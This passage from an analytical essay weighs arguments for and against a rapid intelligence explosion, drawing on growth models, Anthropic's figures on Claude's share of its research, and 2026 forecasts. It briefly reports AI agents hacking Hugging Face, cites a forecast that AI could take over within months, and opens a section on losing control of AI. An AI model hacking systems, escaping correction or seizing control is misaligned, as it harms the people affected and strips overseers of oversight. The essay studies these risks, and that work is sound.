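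The exponent r also determines whether a developer's relative lead in capability grows or shrinks. At r = 1.2, a developer three months ahead has 1.35 times its rival's capability after one year and 32 times after four years and nine months. At r = 0.8, the ratio falls from 1.24 to 1.14 over the same period.

After one year, the values in the three columns are still close. Measurements of AI capability are rough, and Ord warns that when growth is near the borderline, it may be impossible to tell from the data which path AI is on.

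Not everyone accepts the model's assumption that copies of an AI count as extra researchers. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author wrote *Rebooting the singularity*, and in an online discussion of the paper, the co-author imagines copying a talented engineer called Ava. The copies would start with the same ideas and training but could learn new things, whereas a company that kept hiring people would have to accept less and less able ones. A critic replied that a few copies would help, but that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all of Ava's blind spots. If the critic is right, λ is lower than it looks, which could matter a great deal because in the example with β = 0.3, growth stops accelerating once λ falls to 0.3.

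This model also does not establish premise 4. If A measures efficiency, the equation describes a rapidly growing workforce of AI researchers, none of whom has to be smarter than a person. Ord calls this a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound on what might happen, since the workforce could also try to make AI more intelligent. The equations here do not show how hard that would be.

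### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to reach infinity. People who use these models think something will stop the growth first, but that the equation may describe the growth well until then. Ord also shows that capability is less likely to reach infinity than the standard equation implies.

In the standard equation, any growth that outpaces every exponential also reaches infinity on a definite date. Other equations allow growth that outpaces every exponential but stays finite on every date. For example, suppose AI researchers learn from each other, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, A. Then dA/dt = A log A. If A starts at 2, it reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

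More importantly, Ord argues that improvement comes in rounds. A company has to design, train and test a system before that system can help to build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Capability can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds happen before then, so the rounds have to shrink toward zero fast enough. If they can't get shorter than some minimum, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds.

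In a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed reaches infinity after four years. If every doubling must take at least a month, speed stays finite but still grows extremely fast. After four years, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start, and from then on their speed doubles every month, which is more than 4,000-fold a year.

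Real generation times vary widely. According to Ord, replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, improving pretraining takes months, and improving the software around a fixed model may take seconds. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements soon. A compulsory wait between models, like the one Amodei has proposed, would directly lengthen the generation time. Ord suggests requiring developers to report their generation times.

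He thinks an explosion could plausibly start at the pace of human research and speed up as AI shortens each round of research. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as capability nears some ceiling. The ceiling might come from training data, neural network design or silicon chips, and it could be well below the limits of intelligence itself. Premise 4 therefore requires growth to be rapid and to continue until AI greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain.

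But the premise doesn't depend on accelerating growth. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and had no further effect, the world would get a decade of AI progress every year.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives another reason to expect a limit. In Luuk's simulations, more intelligent agents are better at choosing which idea to test, but their tests take just as long as those of other agents. An agent that always chooses the best idea can therefore be at most ten times as fast as one that does so a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses. When tests took 100 times as long, as they might in a laboratory, even the agent that always chose the best idea took about 95 times as long to finish.

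This is a good argument against instant breakthroughs in biology or engineering, but a weaker one against a loop in AI research, where most experiments run on computers. Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital work. A better researcher might also design quicker tests, for example by learning more from small models. The simulations do not account for this.

### How much AI research Claude already does

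Anthropic has published detailed figures on its own use of AI in research, including some in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). It gave newer figures on code when it filed to go public, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In September it also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" and said it would publish such measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

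| Measure | Result | How Anthropic measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 and over 90% in September, up from a few percent before February 2025 | Authorship of the code it added to its codebase |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 and over 45 times in the third | Amount of code added (lines, for the earlier figure) |
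| Output of research staff with Claude, compared with no AI | 4 times as much in March 2026 | Median estimate in a poll of 130 employees |
| Share of AI research and development led by Claude | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |

The first two rows measure the amount of code, which can grow much faster than progress. Anthropic wrote that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Some of the extra code goes into tools and repairs that nobody would have bothered with before. The poll relies on employees' guesses about what they would have done without AI, and Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. The 26 percent figure covers work that people still supervise, and Claude models judged Claude's contribution.

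AI speeds up research much less than it speeds up coding. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That is far less than the 45-fold increase in code. One reason is that the slower parts of a job soon take up most of the time. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast.

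Claude does best when someone else has set a goal with a clear score. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

In another experiment, AI agents worked on how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of it in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

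There is less evidence that Claude can choose what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice about what to do next, and asked its models what they would have done. In 64 percent of cases, another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice. The best model in November 2025 scored 51 percent. Because Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, this doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgement, but it does suggest that Claude's judgement is improving.

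Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from routine work, such as scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Great new ideas are rare, so AI could speed up research a lot even if people kept choosing the direction of the research. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers a drastic acceleration imminent. But if people have to make some of the decisions, they will eventually limit how fast research can go. If their part takes 5 percent of the time today and AI can't shorten it, research can become at most 20 times as fast.

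### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Having AI do all the research wouldn't guarantee it, contrary to what Good assumed in 1965, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

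Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration concerns algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given capability. A 1 percent rise in efficiency affects the speed of further improvement in two ways. Existing discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms. If the two effects together raise the speed by more than 1 percent, the acceleration sustains itself. In the standard model, the first effect is 1 − β and the second is λ, so the condition is the same as r > 1. But Cunningham and colleagues let both effects change over time, so acceleration can start and later stop.

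To check whether the condition holds today, the paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. The paper assumes that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, and therefore that doubling effort eventually doubles efficiency. Epoch AI's data imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The acceleration would sustain itself only if those 4.5 points at least doubled research productivity, which requires a gain of roughly 15 percent per point.

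They estimate that each point has actually raised engineers' productivity by about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. The poll of Anthropic's staff suggests that productivity has quadrupled since then, which would be about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, it would have risen about ninefold.

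The estimate is very rough, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. The fourfold productivity gain is probably too high, and it is for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If productivity only doubled, each point added about 4 percent to it. Each point also probably adds more now than it did in early 2025, which an average over the whole period would not show.

The 15 percent threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. If that estimate and their other assumptions are right, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and a gain of 9 percent per point would exceed it. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year because companies run so much more AI, which would raise the threshold. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows what developers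 should measure. It also gives some evidence that the acceleration was not sustaining itself by mid-2026, but that evidence could soon be out of date.

### Bottlenecks and narrow progress

A shortage of computing power is the most obvious thing that could slow the loop. AI systems that do research need chips to run on, and they need more chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and other training. If a company had a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of them would be waiting for chips. It is unknown how well more thought can replace more experiments, and the one attempt to measure this that Cunningham and colleagues cite was inconclusive.

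Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they help. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year in the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold in small ones. If most discoveries help only very large models, a loop that ran on a fixed number of chips would slow down. But developers may have found such algorithms because they were building larger models, and they might find different ones if chips were scarce.

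Data could also run short, particularly for skills that people rarely write about, although AI may help produce new training data. Human labour remains a bottleneck as long as AI can do only part of the research. More capable AI also earns more money, which pays for chips, data and staff to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues include this wider loop in their model, but expect it to work more slowly than improvements in software.

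Even within software, AI may speed up some parts and not others. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other stage still uses as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the remaining parts.

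They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could improve quickly at coding, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but slowly at tasks with no clear score. Such a system would be an extraordinary AI engineer but not a superintelligence. It might become one if it discovered, for instance, how to make AI learn new tasks from very few examples.

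AI can also become more useful to customers without becoming better at AI research. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a system can keep getting better while the procedure that improves it stays the same. In that case people still drive the progress, and there is no loop of the kind premise 4 requires.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case against the growth assumption in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He criticises the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, arguing that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that its defenders have offered very little. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

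Rapid growth often stops. The world's population growth had been speeding up for so long that a well-known 1960 model predicted an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed instead. Thorstad thinks defenders of an intelligence explosion make a similar mistake when they rely on a few years of rapid progress. The philosopher David Chalmers supported the claim that smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained.

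Thorstad's most important objection is that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves, regardless of who works on them.

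He is right about this, but harder problems slow the loop only if the difficulty grows faster than the research workforce. In his own example of computer chips, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or some 21 times over that period, so each doubling took about 14 percent more research effort than the one before. But if AI running on the chips had done the research, each doubling in computing power would have roughly doubled the workforce. Research can therefore become much less productive without stopping an explosion, although this calculation leaves out the cost of factories and the laws of physics, so it doesn't show that chips could really improve themselves this way. The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu similarly argue, in a passage quoted in Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, that increasing returns are still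 possible if the returns to research diminish slowly enough.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and several other tasks. Ord's paper contains a partial reply, which is that chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. This doesn't refute Thorstad, because neither scale measures how good a machine is at AI research. The argument therefore has to rest on direct measures of research productivity, such as the one Cunningham and colleagues attempt.

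He also objects that AI faces physical limits. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits matter less for software, which can improve without new chips, although software has limits too. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows a machine to think far more efficiently than today's AI does, but this doesn't show that anyone can build one soon.

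His objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine tenths of a process becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times as fast. *Rebooting the singularity* replies to critics like Thorstad by distinguishing a strong version of the hypothesis from a weaker one, which is easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Ord's example of a steady tenfold speed-up supports this reply.

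How much this supports premise 4 depends on how far superintelligence is from AGI. If human researchers would need 20 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, a tenfold speed-up would cut that to two. If they would need 500 years, the same speed-up would still leave 50, and the transition could be quick only if research kept accelerating.

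## The case for gradual progress

Many researchers expect AI to change the world a great deal, but slowly enough for people to manage the change. Some doubt that AI can improve as fast as premise 4 requires. Others accept that it might, but think companies and public institutions will take decades to put it to use. If they are right, people will have time to learn from each generation of AI before the next one has much effect.

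### Three claims about speed

The case usually combines three claims:

- Capability rises without jumps, so each new system is only somewhat better than the last.
- Effects on the world lag behind capability.
- Society has time to notice mistakes and correct them.

Smooth progress in AI could still have almost immediate effects if small improvements arrive every few weeks and a company that already uses AI can switch to a better model in an afternoon. Even when effects come slowly, people may fail to correct their mistakes. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923 and health experts warned against it within two years, but drivers in Algeria could still buy it in 2021.

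In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides the opposing view in a similar way. People who expect superintelligence soon believe that AI will automate AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that these systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each belief concerns both the direction of change and its speed, so someone can accept the direction but doubt the speed.

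### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for gradual progress is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. This is their median expectation, and they do not claim progress will ever stop.

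Their argument divides progress into steps, each with its own speed limits. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the steps with legal research:

| Step | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method or a more capable model | A better language model | Experiments take time, and some knowledge comes only from the outside world |
| Innovation, which turns the method into a product | A legal research tool that uses the model | The product has to work reliably for real users |
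| Adoption by a person or organisation | One law firm starts using the tool | Staff need training, and managers need reasons to trust it |
| Diffusion through society | Most law firms reorganise their work around such tools | Organisations, professions and laws change slowly |

Electrification shows how long the last step can take. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but at first most owners replaced a steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories around the flow of work.

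Slow adoption can also hold back innovation. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the example of self-driving cars. A developer needs many cars on the road to find the rare situations that its software handles badly, but it can't put many there until the software is safe.

The slides also distinguish the number of users from the amount of use. In 2024, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Even if it cut the time for that work by a quarter, it would save less than 1 percent of all working time. Use has grown since, but Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, still thinks people are taking up the technology "in the most normal way imaginable".

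Rules slow progress further. In some of the simulations described earlier, Luuk required agents to wait for approval at certain points. In digital work without these approvals, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When both had to wait for approval, the highly intelligent agent finished only 2.8 times as fast.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, rejected the idea of a lag in adoption. He called it an excuse for models that lacked the abilities employers needed. He argued that skilled immigrants start work in a new economy almost immediately, so an AI system that could do a skilled person's job should spread quickly too.

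This is a good objection because the length of the lag depends on what AI can do. A tool that works only in a redesigned workplace will spread slowly, but a system that could redesign the workplace and fix its own mistakes would need much less help from people. The history of electricity is therefore better evidence about AI that does parts of people's jobs than about AGI.

Some critics object to the word "normal" instead. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan seems to expect steady progress toward something like AGI over the next few decades. Systems that could replace people in much of their work would bring extraordinary change, even if it came gradually. *AI is Not Normal Technology* likewise argues that slow change can be unprecedented.

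A lag also protects people only from harms that come through ordinary adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote in May 2026 that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Their answer is resilience, meaning defences spread across society. The same problem applies to loss of control, as when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face without needing Hugging Face to adopt them first.

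### How far this view depends on self-improvement

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the possibility of a fast takeoff. Narayanan has since stated the view more conditionally. In his July keynote to a major machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but says he is not very worried about it, because no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He defended the framework again in October in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

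Narayanan explained his doubts about self-improvement in September, after Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. He argued that people were reading too much into the figure. AI can take over a task without taking over the process it belongs to, and automating the process does not necessarily make progress faster. Many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, but they ship software only moderately faster, still need engineers, and have not clearly improved the results for users.

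He expects something similar in research, with AI doing the tasks people understand well enough to specify and people doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between them. Research could also suffer if everyone uses similar models and their ideas become more alike. Individual scientists have become more productive for decades while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down.

Narayanan thinks the remaining human bottleneck is good because it gives people points at which to oversee AI. But he accepts that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, could remove that oversight. He thinks regulating such a loop is more promising than limiting computing power.

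This concession is important because the lag between capability and its effects gives society time only if capability doesn't advance rapidly in the meantime, so the lag alone can't refute premise 4. Narayanan's stronger argument against premise 4 is his prediction that research will still need people. The evidence from software supports him so far, but companies have let AI write most of their code for only about a year, a very short time compared with the decades that factories took.

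### A slow takeoff is still fast

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a different case for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expected that before anyone built an extremely powerful AI, someone would build a slightly worse one. Even the worse one would be very profitable, so developers would have good reason to build it first, making a large jump from a single invention less likely.

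Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas the world economy grows by about 3 percent a year and takes about 23 years to double. If successive doublings took four years, two years and one year, output would rise eightfold in seven years, and he would still call this slow.

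A slow takeoff in this sense means that AI affects the world earlier. If AI reaches a given level in 2035 through a sudden jump, life in 2033 may look fairly ordinary, but if it reaches that level gradually, the systems of 2033 are already transforming the economy. Christiano expected very powerful systems to precede extremely powerful ones by years, rather than months or decades.

People who expect a jump often point to human evolution. Our brains are not very different from those of chimpanzees, but our technology is far more powerful. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so a large improvement was available once that ability began to matter. AI developers try to make every generation useful, so they should find such improvements sooner.

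This is a plausible reason to expect fewer jumps, but gradual progress also keeps rivals close together, and in Roussel and colleagues' model nearly equal rivals have the most reason to race. Gradual progress would give governments more warning than a jump would, but perhaps only a few years.

Christiano now expects less time than that. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November he said very rapid progress was likely very soon and AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. If world output soon doubled in a single year, that would be a fast takeoff by his 2018 test, because output has not yet doubled over any four-year period. His argument about small steps could still hold, since the steps could follow each other very quickly.

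### LeCun's doubts about language models

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that machines will eventually surpass people but that larger language models are the wrong way to get there. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence to work on world models, which he considers the missing part of AI. A world model learns from video and other sensory data to predict what an AI's actions will cause, so that the AI can plan.

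In one argument, LeCun compares how much data children and large language models learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 100 trillion bytes. That is comparable to all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text leaves out most of what children learn about how the world works.

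Another argument is that errors compound as a language model writes, one token, or fragment of text, at a time. Suppose each token has an independent chance e of taking the answer irreversibly off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1 percent, that chance is 37 percent after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 percent after 10,000.

The results of 2026 count strongly against this second argument. Models now write long programs and proofs, including OpenAI's proof of a Millennium Prize problem. The formula holds only if mistakes are permanent, but a model can test its work, find errors and go back. The results also make it hard to argue that systems built on language models can't reason.

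Successes in mathematics and programming are weaker evidence about the physical world. Both fields consist of symbols, and a computer can often check the answer, so they suit today's training methods unusually well. Success there doesn't show that the same methods would produce a competent plumber or surgeon. LeCun's view is also getting harder to test, because leading models now learn from images and practice as well as text.

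Even if LeCun is right, premise 4 might still be true, because the loop needs only the narrow skills that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from broad ones. AI with a poor understanding of the physical world might help develop the world models that LeCun wants. His view is a stronger objection to the claim that today's methods lead directly to superintelligence than to the claim that they could start a loop that leads there.

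### What the results of 2026 show

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents do paid freelance projects, such as designing a product or animating a video, at least as well as the human professionals who completed them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percent.

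The rise is serious evidence against the expectation that models would keep doing well in tests but remain of little use in paid work, because these tasks are not artificial exam questions. It is less clear whether the quality of the models' work jumped. The index counts only work that reaches a professional standard, so quality could improve steadily for a long time and the score would still rise sharply once much of the work met that standard.

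Reliability can produce a similar effect in real jobs. Suppose a job has five steps, AI has the same independent chance of completing each one, and a single failure ruins the job. At 41.3 percent per step, AI would finish about 1 percent of jobs. At 90 percent it would finish 59 percent, and at 99 percent it would finish 95 percent. An occupation might therefore seem safe from AI for years and then change quickly, even if AI improved gradually.

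Epoch AI, a research group, found a much larger gap between models and its own staff. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

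In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This preference matters for recursive self-improvement because a system that can't recognise better work may have trouble deciding which of its own ideas to pursue.

The two results are compatible. A freelance project usually comes with a clear brief, while much of a researcher's job is to work out what matters. An account of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, *Lab vs. Life*, describes the same pattern, in which tasks that are easier to measure are less likely to resemble real professional work. But an average of 82 percent is fairly close, and a model that fails every task by a small margin may soon pass many of them.

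Software provides the best direct evidence of a lag. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

Coding is only part of the work behind a release, which could explain much of the difference. If coding makes up 36 percent of that work, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, releases rise by 30 percent. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it. Narayanan expects such bottlenecks to last because some work is hard to specify. If Patel's 2025 objection is right, they would disappear once AI could do the rest of the job. The study can't show which view is right, because the AI it measured was good at coding and worse at much of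 the rest.

### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and published the interviews in March 2026 in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

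Twenty of the 25 people named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints, most often computing power. So at least 11 people considered the risk severe but had doubts about explosive growth. One researcher at a leading company thought that people wrongly treated self-improvement as all or nothing, when it was already happening gradually.

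Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that does AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Epoch AI's results a year later also suggest this.

The interviews are also relevant to whether society would have time to correct mistakes. Seventeen participants raised the concern that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. This could happen without explosive progress, because institutions can also fall behind progress that is merely fast.

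The study can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 agreed, ten of whom came through recommendations and professional contacts. People who worry about the subject may have been more willing to talk about it. The difference between company and university researchers also has more than one possible cause. Company researchers see unreleased models, but their employers also have reason to impress investors. Some academics said that talk of an intelligence explosion could damage their reputation.

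### Two forecasts that seem to conflict

The interviews took place before most of the results of 2026, and several prominent forecasters have changed their minds since. A November report by METR prompted many of the changes. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as they used to in two. METR attributed 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty.

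By that estimate, AI added about 0.8 years of progress to the year. This fits Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. But Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

After the report, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. The forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) differ greatly from those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting events.

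| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the forecast | The update's authors | A panel of experts and superforecasters |
| Date | November 2026 | April and May 2026 |
| Narrower milestone | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | None in this comparison |
| Forecast for it | Likely in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down substantially | |
| Broader milestone | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
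| Forecast for it | A 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century |

Some of the gap between the forecasts exists because they ask different questions. AI could replace the best AI researchers long before it could replace the best lawyers, teachers and managers, so the first forecast for 2027 doesn't contradict the panel's dates. The panel's milestone also requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one profession that is hard to automate could delay it for years, whereas "virtually all tasks" allows some exceptions.

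The AI Futures Project's broader milestone is harder in another respect, because a top expert is better than a professional at the 90th percentile. The panel also had to assume that the milestone would arrive this century, and ruling out a later arrival or none at all tends to make the panel's dates earlier. These differences mean the forecasts are further apart than they look.

The panel answered before METR's report and might give earlier dates today. But wording and a few months of news can't fully explain a difference of about two decades on roughly similar questions. The AI Futures Project expects that once AI can do AI research, it will quickly solve the remaining problems. People who doubt this have much less reason to expect such an early date.

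Patel has also shortened his forecast for superintelligence. Earlier in 2026 he expected it to take at least most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects it by 2030, mainly because AI has improved so fast in fields where a computer can check the answer. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still agrees that today's models lack basic abilities to learn and that this makes them less productive in ordinary jobs. His new forecast depends on AI research being automated first and the automated researchers then supplying the missing abilities.

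Other well-informed observers remain unconvinced. In September, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that no explosion was imminent. The economist Noah Smith doubts in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the safety debate should focus on one. The short forecasts deserve serious attention because they respond to new evidence, but much of that evidence comes from one company over one year.

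### Whether competition shortens the lag

A company that expects AI to make its rivals cheaper or faster has a reason to adopt it before it is ready. Governments can add to this pressure. China's AI Plus plan aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. If such efforts succeed, AI adoption could take considerably less time than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

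History suggests that competition can speed up adoption only so much. American factories took about forty years to electrify, even though their owners competed with each other. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes Narayanan's view that adoption follows human behaviour and business models rather than how fast capabilities improve. Competition can't make a clinical trial finish sooner or let a bank ignore its regulator when another bank has a better model.

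AI may still spread faster than electricity did, because it reaches customers over the internet, without new wiring, and new companies can organise their work around it from the start. In software, many teams went from writing part of their code with AI to writing almost all of it that way within about a year. But software releases rose only slightly, which suggests that competition can speed up the use of AI much more than its benefits. Society may then have to deal with a new technology's mistakes before getting most of the gains.

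Competition gives companies reasons both to release their models and to keep them private. Twelve of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed said companies would keep AI that can do AI research to themselves, because releasing it would help their rivals. Ten said companies would have to sell it, because they need revenue and investors. If companies keep their best models private, the public will see less of what is coming and so have less time to prepare.

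The lag is probably shortest inside the AI companies. They invent the models, build the tools and use them, so they don't have to find customers or wait for another organisation to change. This may help explain why Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew so quickly in 2026. The limits described in *AI as Normal Technology* are therefore weakest where premise 4 requires fast change.

The human bottleneck that Narayanan relies on is also weakest in a race, because every decision that waits for a person gives a rival time to catch up. One professor told Field and colleagues that once people became the bottleneck, companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means". Companies can do this only if AI is good enough at the remaining work, and Epoch AI's results suggest that it isn't yet. If it becomes good enough, a company that voluntarily keeps people in the loop will move more slowly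 than one that doesn't.

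## Whether people could control AI more capable than themselves

Premise 5 is that superintelligence built by rivals in a race would not stay under human control. Nobody has built superintelligence, so the evidence comes from reasoning about what a very capable system would do and from cases in which developers lost control of weaker systems.

### Four parts of control

People who control an AI system know what it is doing and can correct, stop and replace it. The earlier definition of loss of control leaves out knowing what the system is doing, but people can't correct, stop or replace it in time if they don't notice that something is wrong.

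People can have some parts of control over an AI system without having others. They may be able to know and correct what it does but not stop or replace it, or the reverse. If an AI ran a national power grid, engineers could read every instruction it sent and retrain it when it made a mistake. But switching it off would cause a blackout, and after ten years nobody on the staff could run the grid without it. A shop can switch off the chatbot on its website or buy another in an afternoon, but may be unable to explain why the chatbot insulted a customer or make sure that it never does so again.

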